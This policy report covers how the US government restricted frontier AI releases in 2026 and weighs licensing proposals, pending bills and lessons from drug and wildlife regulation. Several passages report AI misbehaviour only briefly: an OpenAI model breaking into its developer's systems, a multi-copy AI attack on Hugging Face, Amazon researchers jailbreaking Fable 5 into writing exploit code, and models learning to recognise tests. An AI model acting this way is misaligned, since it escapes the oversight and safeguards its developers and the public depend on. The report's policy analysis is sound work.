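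Outside investigators currently see what companies agree to show them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. This access was unusually generous, and METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove confidential information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

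METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that concern about future access had influenced its editing decisions. If its report discouraged companies from inviting outsiders in, METR might learn less about the next incident. A regulator with a legal right to the records would face much less of this pressure.

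## Government control of frontier model releases in the United States in 2026

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a frontier model and who could use it first. By mid-July, the government had made Anthropic take two models offline, persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its newest model to about 20 approved companies, and reportedly begun choosing who got early access to both companies' models. These steps, taken without a new law, are the closest frontier AI has come to staged approval.

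### Glasswing and Daybreak

In April, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered a preview only to selected partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for defensive work under an initiative called Project Glasswing. A model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and early access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get a similar model.

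Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed this approach as "fear-based marketing". Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began its own restricted release, according to Machine Herald's (2026) summary of other outlets' reporting. The company gave a small group of vetted security teams access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive about security work. This was the highest of three levels of access. OpenAI also ran Daybreak, a partner programme like Glasswing.

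Both companies chose to do this based on their own tests. They also chose the first users and could decide alone when to admit more, which no drug company can do.

### A voluntary review before release

Mythos also prompted the White House to act, but officials argued for weeks about how strict government testing should be and how far it should be mandatory. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the version he signed on 2 June "scaled-back".

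The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer would be able to do three things:

1. Ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
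2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The review therefore comes before even a limited release. It deals only with hacking, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring it under review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices, for example, could not have been completed in thirty days.

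Trump's order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The White House had promised not to use the order to build a licensing system, and ten days later the Commerce Department acted under a different law.

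### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain an export licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented".

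In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company later identified the source as a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

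Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this finding was minor. When the company repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models so others could check. The government published nothing to contradict it. Still, the tests covered only what Amazon had demonstrated, and officials could reasonably have worried about what else the same technique might make possible.

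The government has given little explanation for its decision. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to administration officials, Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

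The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day, after almost 19 days offline. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos.

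By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

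Nobody has explained which of these changed Lutnick's mind. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier can't have made much difference to national security, and the promises of cooperation may have mattered more.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

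Bloomberg published Commerce's letter four days after Anthropic received it. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but nobody had expected one to shut down a chatbot.

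Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the restriction doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted access for every foreign national. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies.

The main difficulty is whether letting someone use a model counts as a "release". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

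Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this to Claude. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why laborious copying should count as a release for AI models but not for other software.

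A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The bureau had also skipped the review by other departments that ordinary licence applications go through. Kessler told the House committee that such letters did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to all.

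### OpenAI agrees to a smaller launch

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

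This was a request, so it needed no legal basis. OpenAI complied and launched GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would vet each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman wrote in a memo to staff, quoted by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

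OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) provides some evidence about the risk. On one hacking benchmark, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT‑5.6 models, was competitive with the preview version of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" level in its safety framework.

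OpenAI also acknowledged that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in phases. So it accepted the principle of starting small, but it objected to the government's role in choosing customers. It said this should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

During the preview, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company also monitored whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. On 7 July it announced a general launch for 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope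 "rest entirely with the companies".

A week later, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials were now dictating which organisations could use new models from both companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, the companies reportedly needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House again called participation voluntary. If CNBC's sources were right, the government could now refuse partners, whereas the order had offered to "collaborate" on choosing them.

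### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House decided not to publish the document and to share the details only with participating companies.

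According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the 30-day review would limit which employees could use a model. The model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had opened it. These precautions are sensible because a government store of unreleased models would attract spies. Several offices would share the review, so it is unclear who would be responsible for a bad decision.

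Secrecy may also weaken a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme. Officials reportedly told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed several uncertainties, including which models the framework covered.

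One leaked term concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework does not restrict them after release, and it depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The source added, "China doesn't care about that." Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

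Extending this control to open-weight models would be difficult, because the evidence that satisfied officials about Fable would not apply to them. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that the administration accepted Fable's return because classifiers would block dangerous requests, and that people who have a model's weights can train such guardrails away. Government reviewers would have to judge what an open model could do without safeguards. They would also have to be right the first time, because nobody can recall the copies once the model is released.

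### Was this licensing?

Adam Conner, vice-president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". He set out the argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and used the phrase again in the title of an October article for Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In his view, the export controls turned each later request into an implicit threat.

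The White House's reply is accurate about the executive order, which makes nothing compulsory, and OpenAI did agree to its restriction. The reply is much less convincing about the government's conduct as a whole. Commerce explicitly imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, so for those 18 days licensing was formal, not just "de facto". Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then gave the best evidence for Conner's broader claim by describing a penalty for staying out of the scheme, which makes it hardly voluntary. At the July hearing, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

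The best test would be a developer refusing a request and releasing its model anyway. OpenAI did not do this with GPT-5.6. Two weeks earlier, it had seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight.

Conner worries most about abuse. With no public rules, he writes, a president could give early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had tried to set conditions on military use of Claude. The Defense Department had been fighting since February to label the company a "supply chain risk".

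A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the export controls continued that feud. The commentator accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called the result "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against the suspicion, because it suggests that officials were worried about the models' abilities and not just about one company. But OpenAI got a polite request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its model was released. Because the government has not published its reasons, it cannot show that it treated the two companies alike, though it may have.

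Although Anthropic had just lost its main product, its position was fairly close to that of the safety advocates. On the day of the order, it repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model, because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

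### The case for acting quickly

DW reported that officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence agencies, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the software flaws that these models find. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, which supports their concern. It also says Fable is the same model with safeguards. A general way around those safeguards would have given that ability to anyone with an account.

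An official who has just heard of a bypass cannknow how far it extends. If it is serious, attackers could break into systems within days and steal data that nobody can take back. The government should therefore be able to suspend a hosted model first and argue about the evidence afterwards, since the developer can switch the model on again if the bypass turns out to be trivial. A hearing like the one for Makena, which took two years to arrange, would come too late.

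This argument justifies the first few days better than the next two weeks. After a weekend of testing, the government could have given Anthropic its evidence in writing and said what would end the suspension. The order also went further than the evidence supported. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but officials learned nothing new from this about Mythos, which a few vetted organisations were already using with fewer safeguards. Suspending Mythos stopped their defensive work, including work by American allies. Commerce could have begun with a partial step, as the European Medicines Agency did with Lartruvo, by suspending Fable and leaving Mythos available to the vetted organisations.

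To act quickly, officials also need to be able to judge technical claims themselves. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes the argument that developers have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how powerful their models are, so the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself. In this case, Amazon raised the first warning and Anthropic gave the most detailed public rebuttal. Even CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards reached the public through Anthropic's announcement.

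### Which parts of a staged regime were present

The table compares the two restrictions and the framework with the five parts of adaptive licensing and with a right of appeal. The last column relies on the executive order and press reports because the framework is secret.

| | Export controls on Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published entry standard | None | None | None, and the threshold is classified |
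| Limited exposure | Approved organisations only, from 26 June (Mythos 5) | About 20 companies at first | Trusted partners first |
| Duty to produce evidence | None, though Anthropic made promises | None, though OpenAI cooperated | None |
| Scheduled review | None | None | Up to 30 days, before release |
| Power to withdraw | Yes, under export law | None | None in the order |
| Appeal | Only by suing | None | The order creates no enforceable rights |

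The government clearly succeeded in limiting exposure, and it showed that it could withdraw a hosted model within hours, faster than drug and pesticide regulators can withdraw products. Both restrictions ended soon after officials were satisfied, so access widened within weeks.

The government has a fair reason to keep some of the entry standard secret. If it published its exact hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them too. But it could publish who decides, what kind of ability makes a model "covered", and what kind of finding would lead to a suspension, without releasing the test questions. Anthropic proposed part of such a standard when Fable returned. The proposal would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a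 real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon bypass would presumably have scored low, which may be one reason Anthropic likes this scale, but officials could adjust it and still have a rule to cite.

The lack of any duty to gather evidence after release matters more. The framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", as one person told Axios, so the government's scheduled review of a model ends when the public starts using it. In adaptive licensing, most of the learning comes after that point. The order does not require developers to study how people use a model, report what they find, or return for another decision on a fixed date. Conner wants Congress, which has several bills before it, to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. That would fix the secrecy and the lack of appeal, but a regulator would still need a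 way to get evidence after release.

Outside auditors might help with this. The SI Force, a White House body, has until 31 December to hire some. How useful they are will depend on whether they can see developers' logs without the developers' permission and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

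## Proposals for an approval regime for frontier AI

When the American government improvised its controls on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, scholars had already spent several years asking whether a licensing law for frontier AI could work. By December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

### What makes drug approval work

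In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". Carpenter and Ezell thought the debate relied too much on vague comparisons of this kind, so they worked out what drug approval depends on. These are their main conditions:

1. A definable product. The FDA regulates a particular molecule, and the law says what counts as a new one.
2. Identifiable firms. Developing a drug is expensive and companies want patents, so it is usually clear who is responsible for it.
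3. Tests that measure the risk. Regulators mostly know where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability.
4. Observable testing. A company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, and the regulator sees the results at roughly the same time as the company.
5. Observable development and enforceable rules. It is hard to sell a new medicine secretly, partly because insurers pay only for treatments on their lists.

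Regulation helped create several of these conditions. For example, the FDA can see trials because the law makes companies register them. The absence of a condition in AI therefore doesn't rule out licensing if a law could create it.

Carpenter and Ezell also explain why a regulator might want a veto and not just a right to demand tests. A company follows the regulator's testing rules because it needs the results to get approval. The regulator usually wants more proof than the company does, so the company tests more than it otherwise would.

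They had four main doubts about applying this to frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody can assign probabilities to some of the harms, and the harm may spread to people who never used the product. It is also less clear whom to license, because one organisation may train a model, another modify it and a third build it into a service.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval regulation. They thought governments could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation while testing methods improved, and then design something better. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal followed this logic by proposing a testing programme whose results would inform a later plan for standards, certification and licensing.

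### What has changed since 2024

Enforcement looks easier than it did, at least for hosted models. Commerce's order took Fable and Mythos offline within hours. Testing has also become easier to observe, because government testers and outside investigators have examined models and records that once only the developer would have seen. But most of that access depends on the developer's consent, and neither change helps much with a model whose weights anyone can download.

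Researchers have made less progress on measuring risk. They have run better experiments, including the laboratory trial with novices, but models have also become better at recognising tests. The product has also become harder to define. In 2024 it was still fairly natural to treat a model as one program answering one user's questions. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of copies worked together, and testing one copy might have revealed little about what the group would do.

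### Checkpoints during training

*Certified Safe* answers some of these doubts by proposing that regulation begin before a model exists. The proposal is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and it would cover any model whose planned training would use more than a set amount of computing power.

The developer would first need a "training authorization". To get one, it would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow, and show that it had taken agreed safety and security measures. The regulator would monitor training. During this time, the two sides would draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. It would run the experiments after training. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" setting out how the developer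 could use the model and which precautions had to continue.

The estimates of the model's abilities are especially useful. If a half-trained model turns out far more capable than its developer predicted, the regulator learns that the developer does not understand what it is building, while there is still time to stop training. Waterfowl managers similarly learn by comparing their models' predictions with the spring count. Early oversight could also cover internal use and unreleased prototypes, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

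The aviation comparison is less convincing for the list of requirements. *Certified Safe* notes that, as of 2024, American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. But aircraft regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations, and they know fairly well what a wing has to withstand. Nobody has a comparable list for a frontier model. The proposal lists the lack of a complete set of requirements and of reliable experiments among its main difficulties. It also notes that a computing threshold might not separate dangerous models from safe ones.

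### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a law that applies to large AI developers rather than to particular models. A company would come under the law once its annual spending on AI research, or on computing power, passed a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change so quickly.

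Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, and a later amendment added the requirement that this training cost at least $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that could work through a problem before answering and did better when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

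Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A regulator has to decide whether to count work that is repeated when a developer restarts a failed training run from an earlier point, and whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a developer uses one model to find a more efficient design for its successor, the successor might be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Lawyers could settle each of these questions, but companies could then arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

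A developer that has passed a spending threshold stays covered when it releases a smaller model, adds a tool or gives a model more time to work, so the regulator does not have to decide each time whether the change creates a new product. The regulator can also set rules for matters beyond the model itself, such as how the company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. Regulating the developer seems the best available way to deal with models that keep changing.

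A spending threshold will miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, so the threshold may miss few companies for now, but it would miss more if models with the same abilities became cheaper to build.

Withdrawing approval is a harder problem. A regulator can suspend one model without much damage to the rest of a company, but suspending the company's right to develop AI would be so drastic that officials might never do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room in their scheme for rules about individual models but do not say how strict those rules should be. Congress could therefore decide which companies to cover based on how much they spend, then have the regulator approve or suspend their models one at a time.

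### Three bills in Congress

Each of the three bills pending in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of one bill, the SAFE AI Act, released a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced another, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

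The third, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, revises a bill from July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original, which set duties based on the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though it also gave the government an emergency power. The July bill would have overridden some state laws, but Trahan's revision does not. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the new version.

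The table draws on Hashim and colleagues' comparison. For the SAFE AI Act, it also uses the sponsors' description in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A dash means these accounts give no detail.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
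| What happens before release | The developer needs approval for an advanced model | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Tests before internal or external use, against government standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditional or staged approval | – | – | – |
| Evidence owed afterwards | – | – | Incident reports |
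| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order |
| When it takes effect | – | – | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That would be an improvement if it replaced private requests with published rules.

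Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and its text supports this. It is the only one they describe as testing models before a company uses them internally, which would close a large gap in a licence that covers only public release. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

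These proposals are all forms of approval regulation, but they show little sign of adaptive licensing. None describes a first licence for a small group of users, a study the developer must finish by a certain date, or a review at which the regulator decides whether to widen access. Incident reports help, but a company sends one only after somebody notices that something has gone wrong.

A few additions could turn the MONITOR Act's approval into a staged one. The regulator could limit the first approval to named organisations and set a date for the next decision. It could also require the necessary study to be under way before it grants approval, as Congress has let the FDA do for accelerated approvals since 2022.

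The 18-month delay is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. A new agency needs time to hire people and write standards, but standards written for today's models could be out of date before they took effect. In the 18 months between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic went from being unsure whether its model could help make known weapons to treating that as settled. The emergency power would help during the delay, but only with dangers serious and immediate enough to justify using it.

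### Setting the bar for blocking a model

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

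With a numerical threshold, companies know what to expect, and officials have a harder time punishing a developer they dislike. Anthropic had good reason to want this after the June shutdown. But a regulator is unlikely to know enough about a new model to judge what is "imminent".

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. This criticism seems right about the initial decision on whether to release a model. A regulator could reasonably need stronger evidence to remove a model that millions of people rely on than to delay one for a few weeks, but the draft sets the same high standard of evidence for both.

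### Who should do the testing

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models directly. Private testers can probably hire specialists faster than the government can, and pay them more. Schiff had become more open to using outsiders by September, when *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

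It is unclear whether enough such testers exist. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that there is no private market for this work yet. ARI wants the government to do the testing first and gradually hand it over to approved firms if a healthy market develops. The group also signed a September letter to Senate leaders that asked for mandatory independent evaluations and government-written safety standards (ARI, 2026).

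Payment could compromise private evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Even METR, which took no fee from OpenAI, felt some of this pressure.

Government testing can also fail if the agency lacks capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

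Drug law once had a similar rule. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, a limit Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. Some deadline is worth keeping because it protects companies from a slow regulator. For AI, a better default might be that a missed deadline lets the developer serve a limited group of users while the tests continue.

### The European Union's approach

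The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, it has instead required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the European Commission can add other models. This threshold is less rigid than the one in SB 1047, since officials could add a model like o1-mini.

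The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. European law therefore has the continuing duties and power of withdrawal that adaptive licensing needs, but it does not control how many people use a model at first. This arrangement works reasonably well for harms that appear gradually in a hosted model. It offers much less protection if the first week of public use could do irreversible damage, or if the developer has published the weights.

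The act is stricter about certain uses. Carpenter and Ezell note that high-risk AI applications must pass an assessment against set standards beforehand. The assessment covers a particular application, such as software that screens job applicants, and is separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

### Cost, competition and foreign rivals

The technology industry has objected for years that rules like these are too burdensome. ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that SB 1047 would seriously hinder the development of advanced models and encourage a patchwork of state laws. A year later, an industry association said that California's next attempt "risks stifling frontier model development without adequately improving safety", as quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become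 first states to enact laws* (2025).

The cost of approval depends mostly on what the regulator requires. Carpenter and Ezell observe that in drug regulation the experiments cost far more than the agency's decision. Frontier developers already run many tests of their own and spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their most advanced systems, so the extra tests are unlikely to ruin them. Delay may hurt them more, because a model can lose its lead in a few months. Limited early access reduces this harm, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-5.6. The objection is stronger when the regulator is short of staff, because companies and their customers then face delays that produce no evidence.

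Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and safety teams and may help to write the rules. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress said that new requirements should not keep out newcomers. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The July FRONTIER Act partly did this by varying its duties with size, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would do the same.

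Exempting small developers protects a start-up until it is large enough to compete at the frontier, when all the duties apply at once. Carpenter and Ezell suggest, though they admit they cannot prove it, that approval regulation may work partly because an industry has few firms. If so, a concentrated market would make the regulator's job easier, and the regulator might not mind if the market stayed concentrated. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would help, as would public testing facilities that small developers could use cheaply.

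Another aim of the 2024 bill was to preserve the United States' advantage over foreign adversaries. One objection to an approval regime is that if American companies must wait for approval while Chinese ones do not, the United States will slow its own development and still face the danger. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this concern by listing harm to American innovation among its five main challenges. But it also argues that national security requires protecting models against theft throughout their development. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the weights, and a developer racing to release its next model may neglect security unless a regulator requires it.

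Foreign competition is a good argument against long waits before a model can be used, but a weaker one against studying a model already in use, because the developer can keep improving its products while the evidence comes in. An American licence could also apply to foreign companies that offer hosted models to American customers. It could not do much about foreign models that people download and run themselves, and a strict regime at home might push some users towards them.

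## What the cases have in common and whether frontier AI fits

None of the bills before Congress describes a staged licence, so the best evidence on whether one would work for AI still comes from other fields. The table compares eight cases and leaves out the adaptive pathways pilot, which ended before the EU had authorised any of the drugs in it.

| Case | Time to a clear answer | How the problem showed | Could a mistake be undone? | Who produced the evidence | Power to change course |
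|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lartruvo | 2 years | Only in a randomised trial | Sales could stop | Company | Yes, used 6 months after the result |
| Translarna | 9 years | Only in randomised trials | Sales could stop | Company | Yes, used 18 months after the first negative opinion |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine | Weeks | Unusual clots that doctors noticed | Use could stop | Doctors, through public systems | Yes, used within weeks to add a warning |
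| Makena | 8 years | Only in a randomised trial | Sales could stop | Company | Yes, used 4 years after the result |
| Flubendiamide | 7½ years | Disputed pond measurements | Partly, since residues stayed in the water | Companies | Yes, used 6 months after the finding |
| Mallard hunting | 1 year for numbers, decades for the biology | Yearly count | Mostly, by the next season | Government | Yes, every season |
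| Northwest forests | Hardly any answers | Few tests ran | Slowly, since old forest takes centuries to regrow | Government | Yes, but nobody had to act on results |
| Glen Canyon Dam | Days for sandbars, years for fish | Surveys of sand and fish | Partly | Government scientists | Yes, but the groups involved disagreed |

Every regulator or agency here had some power to change course, so legal power alone does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The speed and clarity of the evidence distinguish them better. Lartruvo's trial produced results within about two years that left its maker little room for dispute, and the vaccine's clots were unusual enough for doctors to notice. Makena and Translarna stayed on sale for years while their trials ran, then for longer while their makers argued that some patients might still benefit.

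It also seems to help when someone other than the seller collects the evidence, as doctors did with the vaccine and the Fish and Wildlife Service does with ducks. This pattern is weaker, because Eli Lilly's own trial led to Lartruvo's withdrawal, and in the Northwest forests the government was responsible for the experiments but hardly ran any.

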